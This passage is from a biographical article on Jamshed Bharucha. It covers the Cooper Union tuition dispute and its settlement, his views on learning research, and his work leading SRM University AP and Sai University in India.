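The trustees reviewed the proposals with another consulting firm and confirmed on 10 January 2014 that Cooper Union would charge tuition, as Bedford + Bowery's *It's Official Cooper Union Will Charge Tuition* (2014) reported. In Cooper Union's *Board Statement Regarding the Working Group Report*, the trustees praised the group's aims and said many of its ideas were worth pursuing but too risky as a substitute for tuition.

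### The lawsuit and his departure

Opponents of tuition, organised as the Committee to Save Cooper Union, sued the trustees on 27 May 2014. They argued that charging tuition violated the college's charter and the deed by which Peter Cooper had set up its trust. They asked the court to stop the college from charging it, order a full accounting and remove some trustees. The board replied that the committee had no right to sue. Elizabeth Harris reported in the New York Times that the board's lawyers argued the trust required only some free evening lectures.

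Schneiderman's office, which oversees charities in New York, opened its own investigation. In early April 2015 the trustees voted 13 to 6 to tell the office that they would not renew Bharucha's contract, which ran until 2016, if that would help end the investigation and the lawsuit. The architect Daniel Libeskind, a trustee who opposed the move, said the board had "fired the messenger". Other trustees told reporters that Bharucha had alienated people, including trustees who supported tuition, and that they might not have renewed his contract in any case. The student representative on the board organised a petition against him, which she said was about his failure to work with the college community.

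Bharucha's plan relied on new programmes to bring in revenue, and the first was to be a bachelor's degree in computer science. Schneiderman's office had concerns about the application for state approval, and also objected that the college was recruiting engineering applicants without telling them that the degree was outside the engineering school. The office raised this with the board's executive committee on 15 April, and the committee cancelled the programme the same day.

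On Tuesday 9 June five trustees resigned: Epstein, Libeskind, the architect François de Menil, the investment banker Monica Vachher and Catherine Hill, the president of Vassar. All five supported tuition, according to Artnet News' *Jamshed Bharucha Leaves Cooper Union*. Bharucha was himself a trustee of Vassar.

He announced on 10 June that he would leave at the end of the month, more than a year before his five-year term was due to end. The board named him president emeritus and said that the financial crisis was "not of his making" and that he deserved credit for warning about it.

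The college, the committee and Schneiderman announced a settlement on 1 September, and a judge approved it on 16 December. The settlement let the college keep charging tuition but required it to look for a way to stop. A new Free Education Committee, with alumni and student trustees making up two-thirds of its members, had until January 2018 to produce a plan. An independent monitor would report on the college's finances, and two students would join the board with full voting rights.

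The New York Supreme Court's *Consent Decree* (2015) contains no admission of wrongdoing, and the parties dropped all claims against Bharucha. The decree also ended the terms of every remaining trustee who had been on the board on 6 October 2006, which suggests that Schneiderman placed most of the blame on those trustees.

### Did the college need to charge?

In his *Presidential Transition Statement* (2015), Bharucha said he had worked to secure the college's finances for future students while keeping its standards and widening access. The evidence is strongest that the college faced a financial emergency. Schneiderman concluded that the failure of the 2006 plan had left the college likely to run out of cash before the Chrysler rent rose in 2018. Several trustees who had other complaints about Bharucha did not dispute his calculations.

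The college's audited endowment was $735 million in June 2014, but $612 million of that was the Chrysler land, leaving $123 million in other assets. Bharucha writes on his CV that deficits "had drained most of the endowment", which can only be true if he leaves out the land.

Selling the land, as Campbell suggested, would have raised a great deal of money, but the college would have lost its most dependable income. Bharucha objected that Cooper Union had been selling property for years to cover its running costs, and that at some point it had to "stop selling the family jewels to pay the mortgage". This is a reasonable argument against another sale to cover deficits, but it does not rule out selling the land and investing the proceeds, which would at least have made the endowment less dependent on one building.

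Critics held that the college could live within its means, and Schneiderman's findings partly support them. The college had promised savings and abandoned them before Bharucha arrived. He cut about $4 million, which accounts for most of the fall in the projected deficit from $16.5 million to $12 million. The trustees calculated that going further would mean keeping spending growth below 2 percent a year indefinitely, while they expected health costs alone to rise by 7.5 percent a year. They also said that shrinking the college would save enough only if it closed one of its three schools.

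Schneiderman never found that the college could have stayed free. In the settlement, all sides agreed that it was impossible to tell whether the college could become free again in the foreseeable future.

Tuition could not solve the immediate problem either, since only new students paid it. Even if nobody received extra aid, a quarter of the 1,000 students paying $19,250 each would bring in less than $5 million in the first year, against a deficit of $12 million. In August 2014 the college had to borrow another $50 million to last until 2018.

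Bharucha's longer-term plan shared some of the 2006 plan's faults. It relied on $4 million a year in profit from new programmes, spending growth below 4.5 percent a year, larger gifts to the endowment, and steady growth in enrolment and the tuition each student paid. Schneiderman found no evidence that the board had examined these assumptions. The computer science degree failed before it enrolled anyone.

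The most damaging findings concern openness. In December 2011, the board blamed the crisis partly on poor giving by alumni, but gifts to the Annual Fund had beaten the board's own projections every year from 2007 to 2011, and the shortfall was in gifts for the building. Schneiderman found that for most of Bharucha's term, the administration and the board kept denying that the 2006 loan was the root of the crisis. In August 2014, the administration suspended a council that gave the faculty a say in planning. These decisions made it harder for Bharucha to earn the trust he needed when asking people to give up something they valued so much.

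The college and its board rejected the findings as "incorrect and incomplete in numerous respects", according to BuzzFeed News' *How Bad Leadership Cost America One Of Its Only Free Universities*. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the findings at trial.

His claim about access is harder to check. He reported that the share of students eligible for Pell Grants rose under the new policy, but gave no figure. The share had been about 20 percent before. An increase is plausible, because free tuition did not cover living costs in New York, and the new policy added aid for students who could not afford them. The burden fell mainly on families who earned too much to qualify for that aid.

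No court decided, after hearing both sides, whether tuition broke the college's founding purpose. Peter Cooper expected students who could afford it to pay, according to an editor's note in The Architect's Newspaper, but by 2011 generations of students had paid nothing. The settlement relied on *cy pres*, a doctrine that lets a court adapt the terms of a charitable gift, to interpret and modify the founding documents so that the college could charge tuition. The college probably would not have needed this if those documents had clearly allowed tuition.

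### The return to free tuition

In April 2015 Bharucha called a return to free tuition a potential "catastrophic mistake". The board committed to that return on 15 March 2018, when it approved a ten-year plan based on the Free Education Committee's work. The plan called for $250 million in new investment and a gradual increase in scholarships. The financial monitor described it as "responsible and aggressive", but some faculty and alumni wanted free tuition at once. The artist Walid Raad, who taught at the college, and others argued that every year of tuition damaged its reputation, according to Artnet News' *In a Historic Vote, Renowned Art School Cooper Union Commits to Bringing*.

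By the halfway point of Cooper Union's 10-year plan to return to free tuition, scholarships covered 80 percent of undergraduate tuition on average, as the college reported in *10 YEAR PLAN TO RETURN TO FREE*. In September 2024, after three alumni gave $6 million, the college made the final year free for the next four graduating classes, according to Archinect's *The Cooper Union is starting to bring back free tuition*.

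In April 2026 the college was still promising free tuition for all undergraduates by the 2028–29 academic year. Its official price was $44,550, unchanged for eight years, with a half-tuition scholarship for everyone and further aid for those who qualified, according to Cooper Union's *Student Financial Services*. The biggest uncertainty is again the Chrysler Building. In September 2024 the college ended its tenant's lease on the skyscraper and took control of the building, so it can no longer count on that rent to help pay for the plan.

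## What are his ideas about education, and how did he apply them in India?

Bharucha's experiments suggested that listeners learn harmony without being taught it. In 2006, while provost of Tufts, he argued in *Education as we know it does not accomplish what we believe* that colleges neglect much of what psychologists know about learning. He wrote it for Edge in answer to its annual question, "What is your dangerous idea?"

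His first complaint was about college courses. People remember material longer when they spread the same amount of study over time, but colleges pack a subject into a few months, test students at the end and move on. Memory also depends on context, so students may be unable to use what they learned in class elsewhere. Colleges certify that students have mastered a subject without knowing how much of it they will remember.

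He also thought colleges rely too heavily on words. He wrote that most learning is implicit and that much of what drives our behaviour is unconscious. Students can take a course on racial bias and still have the biases they absorbed from the culture around them.

Admissions tests sort people by ability, so the graduates of a selective college would probably do well even if it taught them little. Although it was an uncomfortable point for a provost to make, Bharucha wrote that we know less about what even the finest teaching adds to the effects of selection and motivation.

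He expected technology to make this more pressing. The internet was already taking over the delivery of facts, and he asked whether more powerful sources of information would drown out even the best teachers. He also thought it was only a matter of time before "brain-related technologies" could alter or supplement cognition and compete for students' attention. The first forecast has largely come true, as students now get many of the explanations they once got from lectures from videos and chatbots instead. The second is hard to judge because he gave no date and did not say which technologies he meant.

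The essay offers few remedies. Bharucha was more practical in his April 2012 TEDx talk, "The Dirty Little Secret About Learning". According to Cooper Union (2012), he suggested that how teachers teach may matter more than how intense, rigorous or broad the teaching is. He recommended active learning, in which students solve problems and discuss ideas instead of mainly listening. He also recommended retrieval practice, or recalling material from memory instead of rereading it, and "mixing it up", which probably means alternating between different kinds of problem.

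### How well the claims hold up

The evidence for spacing is strong. In 2006 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues reviewed 254 studies with more than 14,000 participants, who recalled 47 percent of the material after spaced study and 37 percent after the same amount of study in one block. In 1999 John Donovan and David Radosevich estimated the average benefit at 0.46 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

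It is less clear that this counts against courses. In 2008 Cepeda's group taught more than 1,350 people obscure facts, had them review the facts once after a gap, and tested them up to 350 days later. When the test came 350 days later, the best gap was about three weeks. A fifteen-week course has room for a three-week gap, so the finding is a better argument against covering each topic only once than against courses. Remembering something for decades may require longer gaps.

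Research also supports his other two study techniques. In a 2014 analysis, Christopher Rowland found that retrieval practice beats rereading by 0.50 standard deviations. In 2019, Matthias Brunmair and Tobias Richter found that mixing had an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, but the effect varied with the material. Mixing helped people learn to recognise painters' styles and solve mathematics problems, but made them worse at learning words.

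The standard reference on active learning is Scott Freeman and colleagues' 2014 analysis of 225 studies. Active learning raised test scores by 0.47 standard deviations on average, and 22 percent of students in active-learning courses failed, compared with 34 percent in lecture courses. The studies covered only science, engineering and mathematics, few of them assigned students to classes at random, and "active learning" included anything from occasional group exercises to a complete redesign, so the average is a poor guide to what any one method will achieve.

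Selection is harder to study. In 2023 Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman compared similar applicants and found that attending one of the most selective American private colleges, instead of a leading public university, hardly changed average earnings but raised the chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by about half. This partly supports Bharucha's suspicion, but earnings are a poor measure of what students learned. His claim that most learning is implicit can't be tested this way, because there is no common unit for measuring what people learn with and without awareness.

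### SRM University, Andhra Pradesh

After the tuition conflict at Cooper Union, Bharucha spent 2015–16 as a visiting scholar at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. He returned to Dartmouth and taught in the departments of education and of psychological and brain sciences, according to The Trebuchet's *Jamshed Bharucha*. His research had moved from music to the finances of American colleges, which he was comparing using data mining, as SRM University-AP's *Dr. Jamshed Bharucha to Lead New University in India* reports.

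SRM University AP appointed Bharucha vice chancellor in July 2018. The SRM group, whose founder, T. R. Paarivendhar, is the university's chancellor, had opened it a year earlier in Amaravati, a planned new state capital. It began with engineering and added a school of liberal arts and basic sciences in 2018. In a BW Education interview that December, *SRM University AP Is A Greenfield Project, Agile On Its Feet*, Bharucha said programmes in management, law and medical sciences would start from the following year. His CV lists only the schools of engineering and liberal arts as his creations.

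He described a curriculum in which students would do research in their second year, study abroad or work in industry in their third, and finish with a project linked to their career. They could also take courses across subjects, which is unusual in India.

His most ambitious teaching experiment was a partnership with the Minerva Project, a San Francisco company that sells Forum, an online system for active learning. In April 2019, he and Minerva's founder, Ben Nelson, announced that SRM would use Forum, which Nelson said could improve results in classes of up to 400 (SRM University-AP, 2019).

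By July the plan covered introductory courses in the English and computer science departments, including Python programming, communicative English, critical thinking, and probability and statistics. SRM University-AP's *To think is to learn*, reprinted from The Hindu, describes how the classes work. The teacher can lecture for only a few minutes at a time, and builds up each idea by questioning students in turn. Students then split into small groups to write, draw or program together online, while the teacher watches each person's contribution in real time.

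Bharucha acknowledged that some faculty disliked such a sudden change, and that others feared it would fail slower learners. SRM planned regular workshops to help. The Hindu's reporter also worried that the system would favour students who form opinions quickly.

American evidence is somewhat reassuring. Elli Theobald and colleagues found in 2020 that active learning narrowed the exam-score gap between underrepresented students and their classmates by a third. But those students were not necessarily slow learners, and the benefit came from courses that spent most of class time on active work. Freeman's group also found the largest gains in classes of 50 or fewer, which is a reason for caution about classes of 400.

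The announcements show what SRM planned for its 2019–20 courses but do not measure what students learned in them. Bharucha left in 2020, too soon to see a class through a four-year degree.

### Sai University

Bharucha had more freedom at his next university, Sai University in Chennai. K. V. Ramani, a software entrepreneur who had helped found India's software industry association, established it under a 2018 state law. Bharucha became its founding vice chancellor in 2020. The first undergraduates started in 2021, studying online because of the pandemic, and later moved to a temporary campus and then a permanent one.

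Sai opened with schools of arts and sciences, computing and data science, and law. Indian students usually study these subjects at separate institutions, and Bharucha considers integrating them at undergraduate level the university's main innovation (*India's Realignment of Higher Education*, 2024). He created no academic departments, because he thought they discouraged work across subjects, but he expected pressure to introduce them. He kept separate schools as a compromise with students' expectations and with the regulators of legal education.

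All undergraduates took foundation courses in critical thinking, writing and the environment, plus two called Global Challenges and Frontiers, in which a different guest spoke each week. Bharucha taught Frontiers himself. In his *Letter from the Vice Chancellor*, he called active learning "a mantra". He also listed the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga there among the university's advisers and visiting faculty.

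The guest format only partly fits his ideas. It exposes students to many fields and gives them contacts abroad, but they can easily remain passive during a talk followed by questions. Because the topic changes every week, they also get little spaced practice unless the class returns to earlier topics. Assessment came closer to his recommendations, since teachers could replace a final examination with projects or presentations.

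Sai remained very small while he ran it. In August 2023 it was planning a campus for up to 20,000 students, according to Chennai Press News' *Sai University Welcomed Its 3rd Batch of Undergraduate Students* (2023). The enrolment figures come from Sai University's *Proforma for submission of information by State Private Universities* (2025), a filing to the national regulator:

| Year of entry | Undergraduates admitted | Dropped out |
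|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 38 | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 88 | 2 |
| 2023–24 | 79 | 1 |

The filing reports 204 undergraduates for 790 approved places. The 204 seem to include students from all three years, so if the 790 places are for a single year, as is usual, Sai had filled an even smaller share of its places than 204 out of 790. It had also filled only 19 of 37 faculty posts. The pandemic and the novelty of the degrees may explain the slow start, but not why the third class was smaller than the second. The low dropout rate is a better sign, although it doesn't measure how much students learned.

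At the first graduation ceremony, in February 2025, 49 of the 58 students who received certificates came from a fellowship in technology law and policy, according to Dinamalar's *Sai University confers honorary doctorates to three eminent personalities* (2025). Few undergraduates had been enrolled long enough to finish.

### The case for private universities

In a 2024 essay in the journal Daedalus, Bharucha argues that regulation has stifled Indian higher education, and that new private universities can improve it now that the government is relaxing its control. He discusses his work at Sai as part of this argument.

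The main regulator is the University Grants Commission, or UGC. The government set it up in 1945 to oversee three universities and extended its authority in 1956 to institutions that received no grants. According to Bharucha, colleges came to seek its approval even for things no rule forbade. Students choose among science, arts and commerce in the ninth grade, prepare for high-stakes examinations and then find it almost impossible to switch fields.

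The National Education Policy of 2020 called for broader degrees, less memorisation and more freedom for institutions. The original draft proposed to disband the University Grants Commission (UGC) as a regulator, but two years later the government put it in charge of carrying out the policy. Bharucha feared at first that a new maze of rules would replace the old one. By 2024 he thought the commission was mostly preserving the spirit of the reform.

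He argues for expanding higher education in India because demand is unmet. Only 28.4 percent of Indians of university age were enrolled, compared with 59.6 percent in China. However, he overstates the scale when he writes that India has half of the world's university-age population, because the share is closer to a fifth.

He also points out that India's best-known colleges, the Indian Institutes of Technology, thrived because they were exempt from the usual rules. His own argument from 2006 weakens this evidence, because the institutes admit a tiny fraction of applicants through a national examination, and their graduates' success may owe as much to selection as to autonomy. The institutes also receive generous public funding.

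In *One Aspirational Future for India's Higher Education Sector*, an essay in the same issue, Tarun Khanna (2024) is also hopeful about private universities but favours those with several donors. He studied four whose donors shared in governance, so that no single family's preferences could dominate. Bharucha presents Ramani as a rare case of "pure philanthropy", with no business interests tied to the university. This addresses concerns about profit but not Khanna's concern about control, since Sai's founder is also its chancellor. Khanna adds that research at the new universities still lags and may need public money.

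Other critics reject the direction of the reform. Writing in the magazine The Caravan, Agha (2026) blames the 2020 policy for killing the public university and links it to a student march on parliament in July 2026. A writer in Indian Currents argues that private fees make higher education unaffordable for most people.

Sai's figures support the point about fees. Most of its undergraduate degrees cost 400,000 rupees a year in tuition, roughly twice India's average income per person, and hostel accommodation and meals added 180,000. As Bharucha says, this is about a tenth of the price of a private American college, but few Indian families are choosing between the two. Scholarships covered 25 to 100 percent of recipients' fees. Even so, only 11 of 202 students belonged to the Scheduled Castes, historically excluded groups that make up about a sixth of India's population.

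### Since 2024

Bharucha left Sai in September 2024 and became vice chancellor emeritus. Dartmouth College now lists him as a lecturer and Distinguished Fellow whose areas of expertise include "cognitive foundations of higher education", music perception and data science.

SRM has grown much as he hoped. In December 2018 it had about 1,200 students and 80 faculty, and he wanted 10,000 students within five years and 25,000 within ten, with 15 students per teacher throughout. For its 2026 admissions, SRM University-AP advertised more than 10,950 students and 490 faculty. It has passed the first target, possibly late, but has about 22 students per teacher, which makes it harder to provide the close interaction he wanted. The target of 25,000 students by 2028 looks out of reach.

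Sai University is still small but growing. By October 2025, when 50 students graduated, it had 56 full-time faculty and offered a semester at Dartmouth, according to its *Celebrating the Class of 2024*. Another 72 students graduated in September 2026, 50 of them in computing and data science.

Sai University's identity has changed more than its size. Business Standard's *Sai University Confers Honorary Doctor of Science on Tata Sons Chairman* (2026), a sponsored announcement, describes an "AI-first" institution under a new vice chancellor, the computer scientist Ajith Abraham. Bharucha's three schools have become eight, including separate schools for artificial intelligence, technology, business, media studies and allied health sciences.
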